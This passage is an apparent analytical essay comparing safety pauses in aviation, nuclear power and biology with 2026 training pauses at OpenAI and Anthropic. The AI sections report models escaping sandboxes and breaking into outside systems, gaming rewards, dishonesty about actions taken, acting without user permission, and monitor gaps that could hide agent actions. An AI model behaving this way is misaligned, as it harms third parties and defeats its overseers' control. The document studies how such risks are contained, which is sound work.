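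Boeing knew that the race could break. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) traces the reports back to 2002, when an airline found a race split in two and one of the lugs bent. In September 2007 mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's internal safety board reviewed that case and told the FAA it was "not a safety issue". Boeing reasoned that the crack in the lug would hardly grow, that the other lug would hold if one failed, and that regular visual inspections would catch the damage in time.

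The Louisville crash disproved the second of these arguments, since both lugs broke. The argument had treated the lugs as independent, but they held the same bearing, so one broken race could damage both. Fouchier had made the same assumption about his laboratory's safeguards.

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and told airlines about it in service letters in 2008 and 2011. Manufacturers generally use such letters to share information rather than to address urgent safety problems. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing wrote in 2011 that a bearing failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". The letter recommended replacing worn bearings with the new design but did not forbid installing another of the old kind, according to a January 2026 NTSB update. UPS read both letters and decided that it didn't need to change its maintenance. As ABC News' *UPS never required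 inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports, UPS told investigators that it had relied on Boeing's assurance and that Boeing had never added the stricter bearing check to the FAA-approved maintenance schedule.

McDonnell Douglas had given a stronger warning in 1980, when a DC-10 bulletin called the same kind of failure a "safety of flight condition." Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the FAA and the NTSB, pointed this out in a quote in The Philadelphia Inquirer. At some point in the next three decades, which included the merger, the people responsible for the design stopped treating the failure as a safety of flight condition. Boeing could not explain its reasoning to the NTSB because some of the records were missing, including the analysis of the 2002 case.

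At Boeing's request, the FAA then let airlines wait 29,260 cycles instead of 19,900 before inspecting the lugs with instruments, a cycle being one takeoff and landing. According to WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026), the agency approved the change in about a month without asking for more information, although Boeing's application relied on old certification data and did not seem to account for seven earlier bearing failures. The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so under the old limit mechanics would have had to examine its lugs more than a thousand flights earlier and might have found the cracks.

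The NTSB identified ten earlier failures. Airlines had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. Only two had gone to both, and one to neither, so nobody had seen the full list before the crash.

### Release in May 2026

Boeing's engineers concluded that the rear mount was safe as long as the race did not break. FreightWaves' *FedEx's MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami* describes their fix. Airlines would install the redesigned bearing, which has a thicker ring and no groove, and replace it every 4,000 cycles. They would also inspect the mount every 450 cycles with electrical and ultrasonic instruments, which can find cracks that a visual inspection would miss.

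At the NTSB's hearing, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, noted that the failures documented from 2002 to 2009 occurred at between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles. Replacement at 4,000 cycles comes about two-thirds of the way to the earliest of those failures, and the instruments provide for eight chances to spot a crack before then. Those failures involved the weaker, grooved ring, so the real safety margin should be larger. At the accident aircraft's average of about 620 cycles a year, 4,000 cycles would take six and a half years, which is roughly how long FedEx plans to keep flying the type.

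The main strength of the new safety argument is that it no longer depends on the second lug holding. But it does depend on Boeing's modelling and the original certification data, the same kind of evidence that had misled Boeing and the FAA before. FedEx's maintenance records provided an independent check. FedEx had worked on and inspected the pylons at every two-yearly overhaul since 2008, and its technicians found no cracks after the crash, though one bearing was beginning to separate. UPS, which maintained its aircraft less strictly, examined its 26 MD-11s and found broken bearing races on three.

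The FAA approved Boeing's protocol in the second week of May. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx made a test flight from Memphis on a Saturday evening and flew cargo to Los Angeles and Miami the next day, 10 May, six months after the grounding began. The other aircraft had to wait. FedEx's 29 MD-11s were parked at 16 places, including Singapore, Tokyo and Anchorage. The company did not expect permission to fly them home, so it planned to send technicians to remove their pylons for shipment to workshops in Memphis and Indianapolis. MD-11 pilots also took a three-day refresher course.

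UPS had already announced in January that it had retired its whole MD-11 fleet, about 9 percent of its aircraft. TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight* dates the start of that withdrawal to 2023. FedEx had recently extended its MD-11 retirement date from 2028 to 2032 because it wanted the capacity, and the grounding cost it 175 million dollars in a single quarter for hired aircraft, pilot overtime and other stopgaps. Meeting the same condition for return to service was therefore worthwhile for FedEx but not for UPS. The number of aircraft that returned reflects freight demand as much as safety.

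Not everyone accepted the release. Morgan McGarvey, who represents Louisville in Congress, had asked the FAA in April to ground the MD-11 permanently, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. But Guzzetti told WTOP News (*The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall's deadly UPS*, 2026) that he was confident in the repair and surprised the return had taken so long, since the NTSB had identified the likely cause quickly.

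The NTSB opened its two-day hearing on 19 May, nine days after FedEx's first flights. Boeing and FAA officials admitted at the hearing that they had misunderstood what a broken bearing could do. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the 2007 report of a cracked lug had not reached the joint process by which Boeing and the agency review such events, and that the decision might have been different if it had. The hearing mostly produced evidence about how the two organisations share information. FedEx did not need that evidence to know which bearing to install, but it is relevant to whether the next warning about another part will get through. The NTSB expects to publish its final report in late 2026 or early 2027.

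Reuters' *FedEx commande 16 avions-cargos Boeing en prévision du retrait des MD-11* reported in December that FedEx had most of its MD-11s back in service by 30 September 2026. About a week before that report, one of them ran off the end of a runway in Miami. The NTSB is investigating, and nothing published so far connects the incident with the engine mounts.

### Why aviation can be exact

| Type | Grounded by the FAA | Fix approved or order lifted | Length | What investigators knew at release |
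| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC-10 | 6 June 1979 | 13 July 1979 | 37 days | Maintenance had cracked the pylon |
| 787 | 16 January 2013 | 19 April 2013 | 93 days | Which battery cells had failed, but not why |
| 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 616 days | How a false sensor reading led to both crashes |
| MD-11 | 8 November 2025 | About 10 May 2026 | About 183 days | Which part broke and in what order |

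In all four cases investigators could identify a failed component, even when they could not fully explain why it failed. They usually had wreckage, recorded flight data and other aircraft of the same design to compare. Similarly, the five-reactor shutdown of 1979 had exact restart conditions because the problem was one known calculation error. The MAX took longest to return to service, partly because its problem was an interaction between software, a sensor and pilots under stress, and partly because the review kept finding more problems.

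Airliners also produce a great deal of evidence, because thousands of nearly identical machines fly every day and each leaves maintenance records. Engineers can use these records to estimate how many cycles a bearing usually survives. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which 50 to 100 lead to airworthiness directives. The MD-11 shows how such a record can fail. The ten bearing reports were spread among airlines, Boeing and the FAA, and AVweb's *NTSB* notes that inconsistent names and codes for the same part made trends harder to find. Most of the evidence needed to specify the exact repair in 2026 existed before the crash.

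Having few manufacturers also helps. One company holds an aircraft's type certificate and drawings and cannot sell the aircraft without the regulator's approval, so the FAA knows whom to ask for a fix and has strong leverage over that company. The FAA may also have few operators to deal with, as with the MD-11, which only three American airlines flew. A regulator that had to agree on a repair with hundreds of independent designers would need a much more general condition for return to service.

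Airlines can wait out a grounding more easily when they have spare aircraft. FedEx's MD-11s were about 4 percent of its fleet, and it covered the gap at some expense. The MAX grounding cost airlines and Boeing far more, but during its last eight months the pandemic had cut air travel so much that few airlines needed the seats. When delay costs little, or its cost is falling, a regulator can insist on finishing the work. Carter, by contrast, gave the NRC six months because he wanted the electricity.

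An exact condition for return to service covers the failure that prompted it and not much else. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place, a failure unrelated to MCAS. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and released them after 18 days, once it had approved instructions for inspecting the panels and bolts. It also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX until the company could show that its quality control had improved. Mechanics could not check that condition by inspecting aircraft, and the FAA did not raise the cap until October 2025, 21 months later.

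## Pauses by frontier AI developers in 2026

In 2026 two of the leading developers of frontier AI, OpenAI and Anthropic, repeatedly stopped parts of their work because they lacked enough evidence that it was safe. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. No regulator had certified these models the way the FAA certifies airliners, so no regulator could suspend a certificate to stop the work. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

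Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the more expensive stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores the attempts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Many RL tasks let the model run code, so developers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Most of the pauses concerned RL or security tests, and most came after a model had reached something outside its sandbox.

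| Start (2026) | Company | What stopped | When it resumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before July | OpenAI | Internal use of one long-running model | Some weeks before 20 July |
| July–August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | After two weeks |
| July–August | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| August | OpenAI | Work on the Astra model that missed new security requirements | Piece by piece |
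| After 30 July | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Mostly by 31 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest |

### What the companies had promised

Both companies had published rules about when they would stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023, set required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed the company not to train a more dangerous model until it had the safeguards for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that early company policies commonly set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short.

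Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the promise. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, a second-hand account of reporting by TIME magazine, Anthropic now promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it believes both that it leads in AI and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The old promise depended on Anthropic's own safeguards, but the new one also depends on its lead over its rivals, so if Anthropic were in second place it could lack a safeguard, continue development, and still be following its policy. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards against misuse, and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. These goals are weaker than a condition for stopping,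 although outsiders can ask whether the company met them.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked that it had one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) simplified the thresholds to two levels. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises management, which makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall risk did not rise.

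OpenAI kept a written requirement to have safeguards in place during development, while Anthropic made its commitment to delay depend on its lead over other developers. This difference affected one of the pauses that followed.

### The internal model that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company withdrew a model from its own staff. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods, and during limited internal use the model repeatedly worked around restrictions that earlier models would have accepted. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour.

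The pause covered that one model. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

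The replay was a sensible test because it used real failures, but it was small. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the company could not recreate every situation exactly. A replay without misbehaviour might therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened not to try anything. OpenAI also did not publish how often the safeguards caught misbehaviour, and the public learned of the pause only after it had ended.

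### Hugging Face, Astra and the run held until 28 August

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a safer way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

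The second reason for stopping was OpenAI's determination on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work on Astra. Some training and evaluation met this standard, but on 18 August a significant number of Astra tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first. Of the year's pauses, this one had the clearest basis in an earlier written commitment, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

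The largest RL run, planned to train future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and testing continued. OpenAI's condition for resuming the run was to establish "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but it did not say how much evidence or what kind. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that he felt great urgency to advance safety, and the company stressed that the new measures were more than a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

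Under its new measures, OpenAI monitored all RL training and testing that involved tools for its most capable models. It estimated that this added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a monitor raised a top-priority alert and staff could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. A developer that works this way will have many small pauses that nobody outside the company hears about.

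OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. The company published test results alongside the announcement. In one test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, it gave models very hard security tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

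This is better evidence than most of the earlier moratoria had when they ended, since OpenAI measured the behaviour that had caused the trouble. The strength of a zero result depends on the number of tests. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of cases, 300 tests would still miss it about one time in 20. Companies run security evaluations many thousands of times, so even a much rarer fault would eventually appear. The results also described Astra, not the successors that the held-back run would produce. OpenAI could show that Astra, the starting point for that run, behaved better than the previous model, but nobody could yet test how further training would change it.

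### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models, a broader halt than the one in August.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's explanation of how the pause ended. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and ability to shut runs down. On 1 October, it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, now without internet access.

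OpenAI's pause could not stop everything, because the company had to run capable agents to learn whether its defences would contain them. It ran these tests inside the systems it was trying to secure. The Berg letter had created a similar problem for biologists, because the best test of the hazard was a type of experiment that the letter asked them to defer.

The results cast doubt on the August restart, because OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments before 28 August and agents could still get out of them in September. The company took some comfort from its monitoring, saying that it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit. The search also found defects that nobody had been looking for, as engineers did when they discovered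 wiring faults while the 737 MAX was grounded. One of the defects was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many websites, and its maintainers have since released a corrected version.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

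### The release OpenAI cancelled

While that pause was in force, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more often dishonest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and that it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. The article is quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

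OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused. It planned to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later versions of GPT-6, so cancelling Astra stopped one product but not the underlying work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model.

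Altman's description has some merit, since firms often postpone faulty products and such delays are not moratoria. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the decision alongside the company's training pauses as an example of waiting until a model met its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, because a model that misleads its users is both a bad product and a safety problem. A company needs little restraint to hold back such a model. It would need more to hold back a model that customers would happily pay for but that was dangerous to other people.

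### Safety cases before training

On 29 September, two days before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines as a step towards safety cases for RL training. A safety case normally supports putting a system into use. OpenAI wanted to make the case before or during training, because the Hugging Face incident had shown that a model could do harm while the company was still testing it.

As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, the guidelines rest on three kinds of protection:

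- **Alignment training.** Developers should check training tasks for faults and penalise models that cheat, so that training does not reward bad behaviour. They should also track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels at which this would block further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes with recent versions of the model in training, and repair whatever fails.
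- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect unwanted actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

The rest of the evidence depends on the rule about test recognition, because a model that can tell a test from real work may behave well only in the test. Results like Astra's zero would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

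Of the four parts of a safety case (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope), the proposal is strongest on arguments and scope. It explains why three kinds of protection together should prevent harm, and it covers only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. It is weaker on objectives because OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn its practices into rules, whereas aviation regulators have a figure for how rare a catastrophic failure must be. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Frontier developers replace their models within months, while airlines fly hundreds of nearly identical aircraft for decades.

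Relying on several layers of protection also assumes that they will not all fail together. In the September tests, agents escaped containment, but monitoring still detected them, which is how the layers are supposed to work. But a more capable model may be better at both escaping and avoiding detection, so both protections could weaken at once. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on the second lug of the MD-11's engine mount.

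By 18 November, OpenAI said it had added safety cases to its process and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The blogger thezvi wrote that the original proposal might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

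### Anthropic stops its own security tests

Anthropic began to change its training before its own incidents became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes a series of steps that started in February, when the company discarded three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started to earn rewards without doing the work properly, so Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before this began.

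In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a training task together with its software and grader, and Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and allowed each one back only after it was repaired and recertified. Anthropic found that the freeze had still left some faulty environments in training, because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

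On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic found three affected organisations by reviewing 141,000 test runs. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by another Claude model in its own tests.

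Anthropic responded by halting outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, while other training continued. It did not present these steps as required by its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Developers use cyber evaluations to find out whether a model has become dangerous, so a long halt to them would have left Anthropic training models whose cyber abilities it could not measure. Parson and Herzog's condition that a moratorium should not obstruct research into the hazard applies directly here. Anthropic's halt was short, and it had resumed the evaluations under new rules by 31 August.

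Outside testers now had to agree to keep their sandboxes disconnected from the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. They were expected to confirm that each task had a solution, because models often look for other routes when there is none. They also had to tell the model what was off limits and monitor its actions as it worked. Most RL also resumed, with an automatic system that blocked escape attempts. Some environments stayed paused until a person could review them or Anthropic had finished a better version of that system.

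The company searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and reported no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside. It also reported an experiment on the cause of such behaviour, in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training and several public Claude models did nothing as severe.

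The experiment supports Anthropic's decision to spend a month repairing environments, because it shows that bad environments can produce this kind of misconduct. It does not show that these environments caused the July incidents. Anthropic acknowledged this and named other likely contributors, including test instructions that wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

### Anthropic's delay, November to January

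On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The pause was therefore anticipatory, like the one the Berg letter called for, whereas most of the others in 2026 followed incidents.

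He also wrote that six weeks was a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead. Some of the loss is recoverable because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

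UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its own progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic had already repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without an idea of how many remain or how serious the repaired ones were.

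Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models, although it had released updated Mythos and Fable models earlier in November. It promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones, but exempted safety research. The wait is meant to slow a process in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, more than four times as long as his own company's wait.

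OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, asking developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

### What outsiders could check

A halted product release is the easiest part of a pause to check. Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, but training takes place inside a company's own computing centres, and the public dates of every training pause in 2026 came from the company that paused.

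Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its latest delayed pretraining run, or will see the day when pretraining begins. It also points out that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares started trading on 19 November. But the company had already disclosed on 26 October, in the prospectus it filed before selling shares, that it had decided to postpone pretraining "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic accepted that Anthropic had moved something. The prospectus is evidence of a delay, but it doesn't show whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

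Independent reviewers have seen more. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had already published that review while Anthropic was still planning its own. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, also did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

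Their finding shows why access matters, because OpenAI's statement about the September pause relied on its monitors noticing an escape. The pilot took place earlier in the year, so it did not cover the systems that OpenAI restarted on 1 October. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. An evaluator with that kind of access could in principle confirm in January whether Anthropic has met its own standard, if the company first writes that standard down.

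## What started each pause: forecast risks and actual incidents

Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026 without waiting for an incident, but most of the year's other AI pauses began after a model had reached systems outside its sandbox. Older pauses divide similarly. Biologists stopped experiments in 1974 because of what the experiments might do, while the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 because an engine had come off one in Chicago. A few pauses fit neither description well, because the incident happened in a different field or because people still dispute whether it was connected to the paused activity.

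| Type | Pause | Earliest clear warning (time before the pause) | Triggering event (time before the pause) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipatory | Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Pollack's call to Berg (3 years) | None |
| Anticipatory | New reactors in California, June 1976 | Failure of the Kansas waste site (4 years) | None |
| Anticipatory | Five reactors, March 1979 | Owner reports a calculation error (5 months) | None |
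| Anticipatory | Bird flu experiments, January 2012 | Biosecurity board objects to full publication (1 month) | None |
| Anticipatory | Some work on OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI's finding about Astra's cyber abilities (days) | None |
| Anticipatory | Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | No single warning | None |
| Mixed | GMO approvals, late 1998 | No single warning | BSE announcement (2½ years) |
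| Mixed | US funding for some virus research, October 2014 | Bird flu dispute (almost 3 years) | Anthrax mishap (4 months) |
| Mixed | US funding for "dangerous" research, May 2025 | Bird flu dispute (13 years) | Start of COVID-19 (about 5 years) |
| Incident | New reactor licences, spring 1979 | Davis-Besse (18 months) | Three Mile Island (none: the halt began at once) |
| Incident | DC-10, June 1979 | Unclear | Chicago crash (12 days) |
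| Incident | 787, January 2013 | Unclear | Battery fire at Boston (9 days) |
| Incident | 737 MAX, March 2019 | Lion Air crash (4½ months) | Ethiopian Airlines crash (3 days) |
| Incident | MD-11, November 2025 | First report of a broken bearing (23 years) | Louisville crash (4 days) |
| Incident | AI training and testing, July–September 2026 | An Anthropic model games its rewards (5 months before the first pause) | Models reach outside systems (days) |

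The dates of the earliest warnings are the least certain, because they depend on what counts as a warning. The bird flu researchers paused their work a month after the biosecurity board objected to publishing their papers in full, but more than seven years after an expert committee listed experiments of this kind for extra review in 2004.

### Incidents from another field

The laboratory mishaps of 2014 did not involve the gain-of-function experiments whose funding was then paused, and the European governments that stopped approving GMOs had lost public trust over mad cow disease. In both cases, people were already arguing about the activity itself, and incidents elsewhere made the case for a pause more persuasive.

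Mixed pauses have lasted a long time. The GMO halt lasted five and a half years, the 2014 pause lasted more than three, and the suspension that began in 2025 had not ended by late 2026. None of the incident-triggered pauses by American regulators or AI companies lasted two years. One likely reason is that an incident in another field reveals no specific fault to fix in the paused work. The CDC could improve its handling of anthrax without showing that a more transmissible flu virus was safe to make, and research on cattle could not settle questions about genetically modified maize. The mixed pauses were also broad. European governments stopped every new GMO, and the 2025 order applied to any infectious agent or toxin.

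The purely anticipatory pauses were surprisingly narrow given how little anyone understood the hazards. Under the Berg letter, scientists deferred two types of experiment, and the flu researchers paused work on a single virus. Both groups were limiting their own work, which probably explains the narrow scope better than the type of trigger does. California's legislature, by contrast, imposed a moratorium that covers every new nuclear plant and has lasted half a century.

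Incident-triggered pauses began fastest, usually within days of the event, though often long after someone had noticed the fault. They also tended to have the most exact conditions for resuming, but that may be because four of the six were airliner groundings by one agency under one set of rules. The others were a licensing halt that went eight months without written criteria for ending it and the AI companies' own pauses, which had conditions such as "more evidence of alignment". The five-reactor shutdown was anticipatory, yet its conditions were as exact as those for any grounding. Exact conditions seem to depend more on having an identifiable fault than on whether that fault has already caused an accident.

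Fifteen entries are too few to separate the effect of the trigger from the effects of the industry, the country and the period. The entries are also not independent, since the three pauses on virus research came from a single dispute and the AI pauses involve two companies that watch each other closely. The list also omits every warning that did not lead to a pause, including two that are well documented.

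### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at 11,750 feet over Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still under pressure, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The cables that controlled the tail ran through its beams. According to the FAA, the crew landed the damaged aircraft by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived.

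The door could look shut when it was not, because a baggage handler could stow the outside handle, and the cockpit warning light could go out, before the latches had fully closed and the lock pins had slid into place. The NTSB recommended making it impossible to stow the handle unless the pins were engaged, and limiting the damage to the floor if a door came off anyway.

The FAA wrote an airworthiness directive but never released it. *Designed for Disaster* (Design News, 2009), a trade press account, reports that the FAA's administrator raised the matter personally with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division. The company offered to issue service bulletins to the airlines instead, and the FAA agreed, which the agency now calls unprecedented for such an urgent problem. Three manufacturers were competing to sell wide-body jets in a market that many people thought was too small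 for all of them, so the company had a strong commercial reason to avoid a public order.

Airlines did not have to follow the bulletins, though many did. On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door as the plane over Windsor shortly after leaving Paris. Its floor was carrying more passengers, so the collapse was worse and cut the control cables. All 346 people on board died in what was then the worst air disaster in history. Investigators found that the door lacked a plate, specified in one of the bulletins, that would have stopped anyone from forcing the handle shut, although the manufacturer's records listed the plate as installed.

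That false record makes it hard to claim that a directive would certainly have prevented the crash. McDonnell Douglas delivered the aircraft without finishing the modification, according to aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*, which reprints the agency's chronology, and the company might have been just as careless under a binding order. But the informal settlement also left the floor unchanged. Vents or stronger beams could have saved the aircraft even with a faulty door, and the FAA did not require manufacturers to protect the floors of wide-body jets until July 1975.

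The FAA issued two directives within three weeks of the DC-10 crash that killed 346 people. The second gave American airlines until 1 July to make changes the manufacturer had already begun, NZPA-Reuter's *Order to modify DC10s in U.S* reported at the time. The FAA let the DC-10 keep flying, presumably because it believed it knew what was wrong and how to fix it.

Alexander Butterfield, then the FAA's administrator, announced that the agency would now use directives whenever an unsafe condition required a design change. Even so, in March 1989 a DC-9 freighter crashed in Texas after its cargo door opened, killing both pilots. The NTSB's report, *Evergreen International Airlines, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-33F* (1990), lists the FAA's failure to require a better door warning system as a contributing cause, although the agency knew that doors had opened in flight before.

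### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The NRC recorded the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The event began almost exactly as the later accident did, according to the introduction to Derivan (2014), *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day.

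As the valve leaked, pressure in the cooling system fell, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water and interfered with the emergency cooling pumps. The fuel was not damaged, because somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel gave off little heat. At Three Mile Island, which was running close to full power, the leak went on for more than two hours.

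Several engineers saw the danger in the Davis-Besse incident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, found an internal memorandum in which a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered and damaged the fuel. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, independently worked out how the water level could mislead them, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's outside advisers. Walker (2004) writes in *Three Mile Island* that neither the manufacturer nor the NRC found it urgent or convincing enough to pursue.

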